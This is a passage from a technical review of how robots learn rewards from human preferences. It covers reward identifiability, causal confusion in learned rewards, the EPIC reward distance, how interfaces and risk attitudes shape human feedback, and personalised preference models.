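3. The program uses these predictions to estimate the advantage of each recorded action. It marks the action "Advantage: positive" if the estimate is above a threshold for that task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. Expert corrections always count as positive.
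4. The policy learns to imitate all the recorded actions, good and bad, with these marks in its input. When the robot works, the input says "positive".

Suppose the value function predicts that 100 steps remain, and ten steps later it predicts 80. The robot has made 20 steps' worth of progress in ten steps, so the advantage is 10. Freeform Preference Learning also conditions its policy on scores, but it uses a separate score for each criterion that people named.

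Practice more than doubled successful tasks per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failures. The final policy succeeded at least 90% of the time on every main task except the varied laundry. When folding T-shirts and shorts, it completed far more tasks per hour than policies trained on the same data with two established reinforcement learning methods, so the way it used the advantage mattered.

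This approach is only partly reward-free. The value function estimates the return for a reward that Amin and colleagues wrote by hand, which gives −1 for every step, 0 at the end of a success and a large penalty at the end of a failure. The value function is also a separate learned model that scores robot video, much like the progress models in the previous section. However, the method avoids fitting a reward to preferences, and the policy imitates recorded actions instead of searching for the highest-scoring ones. That probably limits how far the policy can exploit errors in the value function, though such errors can still cause actions to be marked incorrectly.

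For the cup, this reward is higher for path B, which is a second faster. The robot would learn to prefer path A only if people labelled trips close to the laptop as failures. Amin and colleagues used labels to change a robot's behaviour in this way, counting a folded T-shirt as a success only if its collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, without corrections or new demonstrations, the robot met this standard 97% of the time.

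### Imitation first, then simulation

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder predicts that robots will follow the path of language models, learning first by imitation on a very large scale and then by reinforcement learning in simulation. He points out that GPT-6 Astra, which was trained partly on first-person video of people and recordings of remotely controlled robots, can already control robots on basic tasks without further training. But imitation alone leaves robots unreliable, and he thinks people can't keep correcting them on every new task. He is highly confident that the solution is to reproduce real scenes in a conventional simulator, train there, and then return to the real robot.

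Reinforcement learning in that second phase needs a reward for every simulated task. Language models could practise on mathematics and programming because a program can often check the answer. A simulator can check whether a cup has arrived, but that check doesn't measure how the robot carried it. The slides from Stanford CS224R describe rewards for robots as "much harder to specify", and suggest using a general reward model or, in the worst case, having people label everything. An MIT team argues, according to a summary by the American research institute IAIFI, that designing rewards and other parts of the training environment by hand is the main bottleneck.

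Coding agents could take over much of this work. In *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck*, O'Shei (2026) discusses research in which agents set up simulations and write the reward functions without any demonstrations. He warns that real hardware remains the final test of the resulting policies. A robot from the company Figure learned to walk in simulation and needed no further adjustment, but Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, notes that this approach works less well for many other tasks. If Vedder's forecast is right, robots will need fewer rewards learned from human preferences but far more reward code.

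### What a separate reward is useful for

Training without a separate reward model makes the learned preference harder to check, because it is spread across the policy's millions of parameters. Engineers can inspect a reward written as a formula or code, and they can test a neural reward model on recorded attempts.

A reward can also be reused on a different robot. The cup weights still apply to an arm with longer links or different motors, whereas a policy's probabilities are for one particular arm's actions. Even on the same arm, the advantage of an action depends on the surroundings. If someone puts a box across path A, the old advantages near the box are wrong, but a planner can use the old weights to find a new path.

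The third use is scoring new attempts. Robots can produce these much faster than people can judge them, so all three direct methods ended up with a separate scorer. Hejna and colleagues' tests used a preference predictor for the human data, GRAPE used reward code and π\*0.6 used a value function. Direct training is most attractive when people have already compared many attempts by one robot at one task, because then no new attempts need scoring.

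## Can the true reward be recovered from human data?

A learned reward is only worth reusing in another room or on another robot arm if it is close to what the person wants. Some researchers expect that more data, or better-chosen questions, will identify that reward. Others argue that several very different rewards can fit any amount of data, so recovering the right one also requires assumptions about the person or the task. Mathematical results support both views, and which results apply depends on the kind of data and on how people behave.

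### Different rewards that fit the same data

If every step of an endless task earns the same reward c, every policy has the same return, c/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Every policy is then optimal, including the demonstrated one, so a program that assumes only that the demonstrator behaves optimally can't rule out a constant reward. The maximum-entropy model can rule it out because it predicts random behaviour under a constant reward, which makes consistent demonstrations very unlikely.

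*Potential-based shaping* is a less obvious case. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add this to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over n steps, the discounted additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. As n grows, γⁿ shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) is left. The starting state doesn't depend on the policy, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999. They also proved that any other added term changes the best policy for some reward in some environment. If an attempt can end, the potential has to be zero in every final state, or the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) would reward some endings more than others.

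Comparisons between clips of equal length leave a different quantity open. Add c to the reward at every step, and two clips of n steps both gain nc, which leaves the Bradley–Terry model's predictions unchanged. In the cup example, adding c per second has the same effect as lowering the weight on travel time by c, so one-second clips provide no information about that weight. With c at 3, the weights (1, 2) become (−2, 2), and the four complete paths have these rewards:

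| | Path A | Path B | Path C | Path D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (1, 2) | **−5** | −6 | −6 | −9 |
| With 3 added per second | 7 | 3 | **12** | 0 |

The arm would now take the slowest path, and it would do better still by never arriving.

### What unlimited data would determine

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which rewards remain possible when a program has unlimited data of one kind. They assumed that people behave exactly as the model says, with a known consistency β. Leaving aside events that can't happen, these are some of their results:

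| Source of unlimited data | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Demonstrator who always acts optimally | Everything except which actions are best |
| Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | Potential-based shaping, and how an action's average reward is divided among its possible outcomes |
| Boltzmann-rational comparisons of complete attempts | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state |
| Boltzmann-rational comparisons of clips of any length | Nothing |

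The last row is the best theoretical support for relying on more data, but it depends on people making mistakes. If someone always chooses path A over path B, that shows only that w₂ is greater than w₁, whereas choosing it 73% of the time shows that w₂ − w₁ is 1. Without mistakes, comparisons show only the order of the options. When outcomes depend on chance, that may not be enough even to find the best policy, because the choice between a safe action and a gamble depends on how much better one outcome is than another.

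Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds of data are enough to find the best policy if the environment never changes. Using the reward in a new environment is riskier. Suppose the arm can slide the cup across the desk, which makes the cup arrive half the time and tip over the other half. A reward of 10 for arriving and −10 for tipping over averages 0, but so does a reward of −10 for arriving and 10 for tipping over. An expert's choices depend only on the average, so they fit both rewards equally well. On a smoother desk, where the cup arrives 90% of the time, the first reward averages 8 and the second averages −8.

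Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. Wherever an action has different effects in the new environment, demonstrations from the old one may not constrain its average reward there. The result assumes that reward can depend on an action's outcome as well as the action itself. Combining kinds of data can help, since comparing a clip of the cup arriving with a clip of it tipping over would resolve the ambiguity. Data from several environments can also help.

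### Separating what people want from how well they choose

The results above assume a known model of how people turn what they want into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped this assumption. They describe a person as a reward plus a *planner*, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. A program can observe only the policy. This alone cannot rule out any reward, because there is always a planner that returns the observed policy whatever the reward is.

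Armstrong and Mindermann argued that the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour, measured by the length of the shortest computer program, is not a sensible one. Someone who guides the arm along path A may want to protect the laptop and be good at planning. Or they may want the cup as close to the laptop as possible and always choose the worst path for that goal. The second explanation only reverses the sign of the reward and then reverses it back, so it is hardly longer than the first. An explanation in which the person wants nothing and just follows path A is probably shorter than both, and a realistic account of human biases would be longer.

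This part of the argument is less rigorous than the first, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. But collecting more data doesn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume perfect knowledge of the person's policy. Their argument also seems to apply to comparisons and spoken remarks, since these are behaviour too.

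They accept that inverse reinforcement learning works well on many well-specified problems, but conclude that it needs *normative assumptions*, which observation can't supply. One example is the assumption that people mostly try to get what they want. Boltzmann-rationality is a precise version of this assumption, so the methods in the earlier sections already make a normative assumption, whether or not it is accurate.

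### Which ambiguities change behaviour

| What the data leave open | When it changes the best policy |
|---|---|
| The scale of the reward | When someone combines it with another reward |
| Potential-based shaping | Never, though it can affect how fast a robot learns |
| A constant added at every step | When some attempts can end sooner than others |
| The order of the options below the best one | When the best option is no longer available |
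| The rewards of an action's separate outcomes | When the chances of those outcomes change |
| Which of two features matters, if they always occur together | When they stop occurring together |
| Whether the person pursues or avoids what they want | Immediately |

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example of the fourth row. If a person ranks three states A, B, C from best to worst, and the robot learns the order A, C, B, it will go to A and appear to have learned correctly. If A becomes unreachable, it will go to C, the worst of the three. The same problem arises in the cup example. Path A is best with both weights (1, 1.5) and weights (1, 3), but if a box blocks it, the arm takes path B with the first weights and path C with the second.

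The sixth row is harder to notice. Suppose the laptop is on the left side of the desk in every scene the person sees. The arm can take a left or right route, each lasting four seconds, and on the left route it spends two of those seconds near the laptop. Consider two rewards that both subtract 1 for each second of travel. One also subtracts 2 for each second near the laptop, and the other subtracts 2 for each second on the left side.

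| Reward | Laptop on left: left route | Laptop on left: right route | Laptop on right: left route | Laptop on right: right route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Avoid the laptop" | −8 | −4 | −4 | −8 |
| "Keep right" | −8 | −4 | −8 | −4 |

As long as the laptop stays on the left, the two rewards give every clip the same score, so their losses are equal however many comparisons are collected. Choosing questions by information gain doesn't help, because no answer about these scenes can favour one reward over the other. But when someone moves the laptop to the right, the first reward predicts that a person who wants to protect it will choose the left route 98% of the time, while the second predicts 2%. A single comparison is then usually enough to tell which reward matches the person's preference.

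Robots can make a similar mistake even when their reward is correct. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites the video game *CoinRun*, where the coin is always on the right and agents can learn to run right instead of getting the coin.

### Accurate predictions from a wrong reward

*Causal confusion* is learning to rely on a feature that merely accompanies the one that matters. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied it on simulated robots with known rewards in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They generated 324 trajectories of varying quality by taking a policy trained on the true reward and making between 0% and 100% of its actions random. A program compared all 52,326 possible pairs using the true reward. The researchers fitted a reward network to these comparisons, tested it on comparisons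 of other trajectories, and trained new policies with it.

| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch a person's itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

On every task, the failing policy scored higher than the good one under the learned reward, so poor policy training doesn't explain the failures.

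In the feeding task, almost every example approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward moving the spoon further in that direction instead of closer to the mouth. These are equivalent until the spoon reaches the mouth, but the learned reward keeps rising as the spoon moves past the person's head. In the reaching task, high speed coincided with high reward slightly more often than not, so the arm learned to fold up and spin.

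More data raised success on the feeding task from 6% with 780 comparisons to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with the full set, but made little difference on the other two tasks. In a preliminary test, asking further questions during training, as Christiano and colleagues did, didn't solve the problem. For a running robot, whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the larger data sets did produce a roughly correct reward.

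The true reward could in principle be identified in these tasks. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, from the reaching task greatly improved the policy and slightly improved accuracy on unseen comparisons. The data therefore contained some evidence against the wrong reward, but too little for the network to learn from. Mistakes in the rater's answers also made the policies worse, although in theory they carry useful information. When the simulated rater followed the Bradley–Terry model, fewer than 3% of its answers were wrong, yet the policies were much worse than when it made no mistakes.

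A reward network also can't learn to reward something that is missing from its inputs, however many comparisons it is trained on. In another feeding experiment, the robot succeeded 97% of the time when the reward network received measurements of the food and 4% of the time when it didn't. Without them, the robot still brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food.

### Adding people's reasons

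One way to resolve these ambiguities is to ask why the person prefers a trajectory. *Masked IRL* uses language in a similar way for demonstrations. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* introduces ReCouPLe, which applies the idea to comparisons. As in the method for learning from remarks such as "slower", φ is the list of numbers for a trajectory and ψ the list for a sentence, here the reason. The program splits φ into a part that points along ψ and a remainder at right angles to it:

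aligned part = ψ × (φ · ψ) / (ψ · ψ)

remainder = φ − aligned part

The aligned part and the remainder both contribute to the reward. One term in the loss applies the Bradley–Terry model to the aligned part alone, so the stated reason has to account for the choice. In the stricter of two versions, another term penalises any difference between the rewards that the remainder gives the two trajectories.

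The main test used a simulated arm and two cubes, and the arm always had to handle the larger one. During training, the larger cube was red in the tasks of picking up and pulling, and blue in the tasks of pushing and placing. The test then swapped the colours. These are the shares of comparisons that the rewards predicted correctly in the picking task, using camera images:

| Training data | Usual colours | Swapped colours |
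|---|---|---|
| Comparisons from the picking task | 83% | 17% |
| Comparisons from two tasks | 87% | 17% |
| Comparisons and reasons from two tasks | 98% | 71% |
| Comparisons from four tasks | 87% | 53% |
| Comparisons and reasons from four tasks | 98% | 96% |

A score of 17% is far below chance, so the first two rewards had mostly learned colour. Variety alone helped, and reasons helped more. In a version that used measurements instead of images, raising the comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 hardly improved the methods without this split. ReCouPLe reached 91% with swapped colours. With 1,000 comparisons per task and reasons for only a quarter of them, it scored 78%, compared with 54% for ordinary comparisons from that task alone.

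Reasons probably helped partly because colours varied between tasks. Nothing in the loss ties the phrase "the cube is larger" to size. If the larger cube were red in every task, the network could store redness along the direction for that phrase and still fit all the data. A program supplied every answer and reason in these tests, so the tests don't show how well the method handles vague or wrong reasons.

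### Asking about what the teacher neglected

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from demonstrations and looks for features that the person taught poorly. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep the coffee well away from a laptop but give little thought to how close it gets to a person. Ordinary active learning starts from a belief based on all the demonstrations, so it has to use its first questions to correct what it wrongly inferred about the neglected feature.

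Their program sorts the features into three groups and adjusts its belief about the weights accordingly:

- For features that the person taught consistently, it keeps what it learned from the demonstrations.
- For relevant features that the person neglected, it discards what it learned and treats all weights as equally plausible.
- For features that a language model considers irrelevant, such as distance from an apple, it assumes a weight close to zero.

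When the robot then chooses questions by information gain, it asks mostly about the neglected features, because they have the most uncertainty left. It can also tell the person which feature to focus on.

In simulation, after five questions, the trajectories that the learned reward ranked highest were on average 13.0% better than with ordinary active learning. The largest gain in any setting was 30.8%, after four questions. In a study with 12 people, the adjusted belief and the explanations each improved the learned reward significantly, and their combined effect was larger than expected from their separate effects. People found questions with explanations easier to answer but didn't significantly prefer them.

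In simulations with one neglected feature, the benefit of explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined. If people think only about distance from the person, their answers don't show how to weigh it against distance from the laptop.

This method narrows down the reward partly by adding assumptions. If a laptop is always on the left, a language model would probably judge the side of the desk irrelevant, and the robot would correctly learn to avoid the laptop without anyone moving it. But if the person wanted the left side clear to write on, the same assumption would lead the robot to learn the wrong reward. The method also needs a list of candidate features. In the user study, the researchers gave the program the correct grouping, so the study didn't test how well the program finds neglected features on its own.

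### Measuring the distance between two rewards

When a benchmark's true reward is known, researchers can compare it with a learned reward directly. Doubling a reward or adding potential-based shaping changes its values but not the best policy, so subtracting one reward from the other would be misleading. Gleave and colleagues devised a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that neither change affects.

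The first step removes any shaping. It replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′ with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ M(s′) − M(s) − γ M̄

M(s) is the average reward for leaving state s, taken over random actions and random next states, and M̄ is the average of M over all states. Adding the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to R adds γΦ̄ − Φ(s) to M(s) and γΦ̄ − Φ̄ to M̄, where Φ̄ is the average potential. Every Φ term then cancels in the formula, so C is the same with or without shaping.

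The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't affect a correlation, so scale doesn't affect the distance either.

The distance between two rewards depends heavily on the transitions used to compare them. If the laptop is always on the left, "keep right" and "avoid the laptop" have a distance of 0. If the laptop is on the right in half the scenes and the cup is equally likely to be on either side, the distance is 0.71. Gleave and colleagues built a reward to exploit this weakness in a maze task. It matched the true reward except near one rarely visited spot, where it gave more reward than the real goal, and policies trained on it failed. Its distance from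 the true reward was 0.02 on transitions from random movement and 0.40 when they added transitions from an expert, which reached more of the maze.

For ordinary learned rewards, EPIC predicted success well, even after the researchers moved a wall in the maze. A reward learned from comparisons had a distance of 0.07 from the true reward and led to nearly the same return. One learned by a form of inverse reinforcement learning had a distance of 0.57 and led to a much lower return. Tien and colleagues also used EPIC on their feeding task. On the training data, the reward learned from answers with mistakes was closer to the true reward than the one learned from answers without mistakes (0.14 against 0.17). On the states that robots reached during reinforcement learning, it was further away (0.16 against 0.13).

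Later work found other limitations of EPIC. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC averages a learned reward's values over situations outside its training data, where those values are inaccurate. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues proved in *STARC* (2023) that a small EPIC distance doesn't guarantee a small loss relative to the range of possible returns. Their own distance also ignores how an action's average reward is divided among its outcomes. In small random environments, it correlated at 0.86 with the loss from optimising the wrong reward, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. But it depends on how the environment responds to actions, so researchers must recalculate it for each new environment.

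### Testing rewards in changed scenes

Researchers usually check a reward model on comparisons they kept out of training. These normally come from the same scenes as the training data, so a model that learned "keep right" would score the same as one that learned "avoid the laptop". In a better test, researchers would move the laptop, block the usual path or change the colour of the cup, and then ask people to judge what the robot does. A simpler option would be to have people only compare recorded clips from the changed scenes, as in the cube experiment, which used a program in place of people.

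Such tests could also show whether better data are enough. Researchers could train one reward model on many comparisons from a single scene, a second on the same number from varied scenes, and a third on comparisons from varied scenes along with people's reasons. If the second did as well as the third in new scenes, varied data would be enough in practice. The cube experiment suggests that reasons help, but it covered only four similar tasks. Merker and colleagues used real people's answers, but they told participants which objectives to pursue and didn't test the learned rewards in rearranged scenes.

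Even a good result would not refute Armstrong and Mindermann. Someone has to judge whether the robot behaved correctly after the laptop moved, and using that judgement as the standard already assumes that people's answers reflect what they want.

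## Do people give the feedback the methods assume?

Most of the methods so far treat a person's answer as a noisy measurement of one fixed reward. If the noise is random, enough answers will average it out. The opposing view is that answers also depend on how the question is presented, who is answering and when. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) compares collecting preferences to designing a survey, where different wording can produce different results. If so, more answers of the same kind may only increase the program's confidence in a reward that fits one questionnaire or one group of people.

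### Programs that answer in place of people

Most robotics experiments can't show whether people give the feedback the methods assume, because they don't ask people. Zhu and colleagues observe that most research on robot preferences uses a simulated rater to save money, and that real people appear mainly in small demonstrations, such as teaching a robot to lift its left leg. The usual simulated rater always chooses the clip with the higher total reward, so it doesn't reproduce the effects of fatigue, missed details or changes of mind.

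In 2021, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, gave simulated raters some human faults. Their formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a memory:

P(A preferred) = σ(β [Σ mᴴ⁻ᵗ r(A, t) − Σ mᴴ⁻ᵗ r(B, t)])

σ is the logistic function, H is the number of steps in a clip, r(A, t) is the reward at step t of clip A, and m measures how well the rater remembers. If m is 1, every step counts fully. If m is 0.9, a step ten steps before the end counts for 35% of its reward, and one 40 steps before the end for about 1.5%.

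| Rater | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Always chooses the higher total reward |
| Random | Follows the Bradley–Terry model with β at 1 |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Short-sighted | Has m at 0.9, so the end of the clip counts most |
| Skipping | Refuses to answer when both clips are poor |
| Undecided | Calls a tie when the totals are close |

Each rater has only one fault, so its effect is easy to see. Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method on two walking tasks and two manipulation tasks. Both methods learned well from the perfect, skipping and undecided raters but often did poorly with the mistaken and random ones, so wrong answers did more harm than missing ones. On the four-legged robot, the skipping and undecided raters were even more useful than the perfect one, probably because a forced choice between two similar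 clips teaches the reward model a difference that hardly exists. The short-sighted rater is different because its errors all favour clips that end well, so asking more questions won't correct them. If the arm brushes past the laptop early in a clip, for example, this rater gives almost no weight to it.

*B-Pref* still assumes that a true reward exists and that people sometimes misreport it. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares policies trained on a program's answers with policies trained on people's answers, using seven simulated data sets. The average score was 78.6 with the program's answers and 75.5 with people's. Nearly all of the difference came from two walking data sets, where scores fell from 108 to 91 and from 66 to 59. On tasks such as opening a door or a drawer, where success is obvious, people's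 answers worked about as well as the program's.

These scores come from the reference reward, so any disagreement with it counts as an error. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips with each clip's total reference reward displayed above it. For some pairs, most volunteers still preferred the clip with the lower total because the other looked clumsy or indirect. Answers like these, which a simulated rater would never give, may be what makes asking people worthwhile.

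### How the question changes the answer

In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025) tested whether the display affects people's feedback. They showed 31 people the same 25 pairs of robot paths in virtual reality, in a video from above and in a first-person video. In each clip, a wheeled robot drove past boxes and a standing person. People's answers agreed only 67% to 69% of the time between any two displays.

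Ordinary noise could explain this. Nobody answered the same question twice in the same display, so the study has no baseline for how often people contradict themselves by chance. Someone who picks their preferred path with probability p each time will give the same answer twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². That is 69% when p is 0.81, a fairly typical value under the Bradley–Terry model.

The direction of the changes is better evidence that the display mattered. When people's answers differed between video and virtual reality, they tended to choose shorter, straighter paths in the videos, while in virtual reality they tended to choose paths that stayed further from the person. De Heuvel and colleagues didn't test whether these differences were statistically significant, but the robots they trained on the answers differed in a similar way. The robot's closest distance to the person averaged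 1.33 metres when it was trained on virtual-reality answers, 1.20 metres when it was trained on answers about the video from above, and 1.25 metres when it was trained without any preferences.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to use this dependence to get people to answer the way the software assumes, for example by total reward or by regret, without changing what people wanted from the robot. Showing people each clip's total reward or regret worked well, but it requires already knowing the reward. Training people to judge by one of these quantities also worked, but when they had to apply the training to a new task, it failed for one of the two quantities, perhaps because the procedure was too tiring. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect in some settings but not in others.

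### Choosing between risks

A clip shows one outcome, but a robot moving among people has to choose actions whose outcomes are uncertain. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, compare two models of how people judge such actions. Under *expected utility*, an action's value is its average reward:

V = p₁R₁ + p₂R₂ + …

p₁ is the probability of the first outcome and R₁ its reward. *Cumulative prospect theory*, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, changes both the rewards and the probabilities:

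V = π₁v(R₁ − r) + π₂v(R₂ − r) + …

v(x) = xᵃ for gains, and −λ(−x)ᵃ for losses

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)ᶜ)

r is the reference point that separates gains from losses. If λ is above 1, a loss counts more than a gain of the same size. The function w exaggerates small probabilities when c is below 1. When all the outcomes are losses, the worst one gets the weight π = w(p). Each of the others gets w of the chance of that outcome or anything worse, minus w of the chance of anything worse.

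Suppose the robot can carry the cup on a detour, with a guaranteed reward of −5, or take a short cut, with a 99% chance of a reward of −3 and a 1% chance of hitting the laptop, which has a reward of −100. If r is 0 and the other parameters are based on Tversky and Kahneman's estimates (a = 0.88, λ = 2.25 and c = 0.69), w turns the 1% chance into 5.7%.

| Model | Value of the detour | Value of the short cut | Chance of choosing the detour |
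|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | −5 | −3.97 | 26% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | −9.27 | −12.93 | 97% |

If a person follows the second model but the program assumes the first, the program can fit their choosing the detour 97% of the time by giving the accident a reward of about −570 instead of −100. That reward would be wrong in other situations, because w multiplies a 1% chance by 5.7 but a 10% chance by only 1.7.

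Tung and colleagues tested this in a two-dimensional simulation of a robot moving among pedestrians. They simulated each action 50 times to find its possible outcomes, such as collisions and progress towards the goal. When the simulated rater followed prospect theory, a program that assumed prospect theory learned to choose better actions than one that assumed expected utility, no matter how many comparisons the second program received. When the rater followed expected utility, the program that assumed expected utility did better because it was simpler and had less to learn.

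As expected, each program did best with the rater it was designed for. The result shows that the wrong assumption can hurt performance, but not which assumption fits people watching robots. Tung and colleagues leave that test to future work. Their measure of success also assumes that the robot should respect the rater's exaggerated fear of rare accidents. Someone who considers that fear a bias would want the program to learn the −100 and then average the outcomes in the ordinary way.

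### What it is like to teach a robot

A program that chooses questions only for the information they provide can be frustrating to teach. As it gets closer to the right weights, it keeps asking about motions that score equally under its current estimate, because the person's choice between them is the hardest to predict. These motions may all be mediocre, so the person sees no improvement even though the learned reward is getting more accurate.

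*Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduced CMA-ES-IG, which builds on CMA-ES, a search method that samples motions around its current best guess and moves the guess towards the ones people rank highly. CMA-ES's samples are often too similar for people to tell apart, so CMA-ES-IG draws many samples, groups them into one cluster per option, and shows the person the centre of each cluster. The options get better over time but still look different from one another.

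Fourteen people aged 19 to 32 then taught two real robots. They ranked ways for a robot arm to hand them a marker, a cup or a spoon, and ways for a small tabletop robot to express happiness, sadness or anger. Everyone used all three methods for both kinds of task, ranking three motions at a time. The accuracy figures below come from simulated users and measure how closely the learned weights matched the true ones over 30 rounds, where 1 is perfect. The other columns are the participants' average ratings.

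| Method | Accuracy, 4 features | Accuracy, 32 features | Robot adapted to me (0–8) | Easy to use (0–8) | Preference ranking (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES-IG | 0.88 | 0.52 | 5.18 | 5.50 | 1.48 |
| CMA-ES | 0.91 | 0.46 | 4.69 | 4.87 | 0.89 |
| Information gain | 0.93 | 0.37 | 4.48 | 5.13 | 0.63 |

Information gain was the most accurate method with four features, but the participants liked it least. They ranked CMA-ES-IG significantly above the other two methods and found it significantly more adaptive. They also found it easier to use than CMA-ES, though not significantly easier than information gain. The study couldn't measure how accurately each method learned the participants' own preferences, because those preferences were unknown. So it is still unclear whether people who enjoy the process also give better answers.

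### Preferences that depend on the situation

Someone might want the cup well away from the laptop while they type and right beside it when they take a break. No fixed pair of weights fits both. Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, let the weights of a mobile robot change with its surroundings:

1. A vision-language model describes the scene, including the type of room, the lighting, nearby objects and whether anyone is there.
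2. A language model turns the user's remarks into written rules, each for a particular context. It can also change or delete earlier rules.
3. Another language model reads the scene and the rules and sets four weights between 0 and 1, for efficiency, speed, distance from obstacles and distance from people.

The robot's policy has practised with many different weights and takes them as an input, so it can change its behaviour without retraining.

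Twenty-four people described how they would like a robot to move through several pictured rooms, then rated the rules that two language models wrote from their descriptions. The models' rules averaged 6.35 and 6.08 out of 7 for how easy they were to interpret. But the participants never saw a robot follow the rules.

The researchers tested a real robot separately, in an office, a kitchen and a supermarket, using preferences they had chosen themselves. When they asked it to stay as far from people as possible, its average distance rose from 1.01 to 1.25 metres in the office, from 1.42 to 2.01 in the kitchen and from 0.94 to 1.23 in the supermarket. The efficiency weight worked less well. In the kitchen it shortened the robot's path from 3.26 to 2.96 metres, but the average speed fell from 0.24 to 0.09 metres per second. At those speeds the trip would take about 33 seconds instead of 14, which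 is probably not what someone asking for efficiency wants. The three steps take about 19 seconds in total, during which the robot keeps moving with its old weights.

### Preferences that change over time

People's preferences can also change as they get to know a robot. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) followed blind people who used a navigation robot over repeated sessions and decided when to let it handle social interactions for them. They often revised their first opinions. Some became more confident in the robot, while others stayed the same or lost confidence in the third week. People teaching a robot to fold shorts also changed their criteria as it improved.

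*Constructive Alignment* (2026) reviews wider evidence that preferences vary with age, circumstances and the act of choosing. Choosing changes preferences most often when they are already weak or uncertain, as most people's preferences about robots probably are.

The standard methods give old and new answers equal weight. In the cup example, an answer for path B cancels an earlier one for path A. If someone chooses A twice in the first week and B twice in the third, the odds return to even, although it is fairly clear that the person now prefers B. Giving older answers less weight would help, but the program would then need more answers to keep its estimates reliable for preferences that haven't changed.

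### Whose reward the robot learns

Suppose two people share the desk. One cares mostly about the laptop and the other mostly about time. These are the rewards of the four paths under each person's weights and under the average:

| | Path A | Path B | Path C | Path D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person, weights (1, 5) | −6.5 | −10.5 | **−6** | −18 |
| Second person, weights (2, 0.5) | −8.25 | **−6.75** | −12 | −7.5 |
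| Average, weights (1.5, 2.75) | **−7.4** | −8.6 | −9 | −12.75 |

The average selects path A, which is nobody's favourite but a reasonable compromise. However, this result depends on the scale of each person's weights, and so on how consistently they answer. If the second person answered so consistently that the program fitted weights three times as large, (6, 1.5), the average would select path B, their favourite, even though they cared no more about the result.

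Averaging also hides how much people disagree. Zhou and Biyik suspect that labels from online crowdworkers mix several distinct preferences, which reward models designed for one person struggle to fit. Replacing the crowd with a language model may hide even more of this disagreement. In *InterSocialBench* (2026), people's choices of how a companion robot should behave varied more than language models' choices.

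Personalised models predict each person's judgement separately. *StARS* (Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from services that recommend films. It learns a short list of numbers for each person and each scene, and combines them to predict how appropriate that person would find a robot's action there. This way, one person's ratings can help predict another's. The method improved predictions on two collections of human ratings, one from 444 people judging household tasks and one from 12 people judging navigation. The first collection has only about 21 ratings per person, so the method doesn't need many ratings from each user.

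Personality questionnaires are another possible source of information. In *RobotEQ 3.0*, Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026) asked ten people to choose what a robot should do in 1,800 scenarios, then had 18 vision-language models predict the choices. Giving the models information from the person's profile improved their scores by 2 to 17 points out of 100. These gains are probably overstated, because the researchers reported whichever part of the profile worked best for each person and model, and the full profile sometimes did worse than a part of it. They also chose the ten people from a group of 20 because their profiles differed most. A fairer test used lessons that a language model had drawn from 100 of a person's choices. On 850 other scenarios, these lessons raised the scores of the five models tested by another 1 to 9 points.

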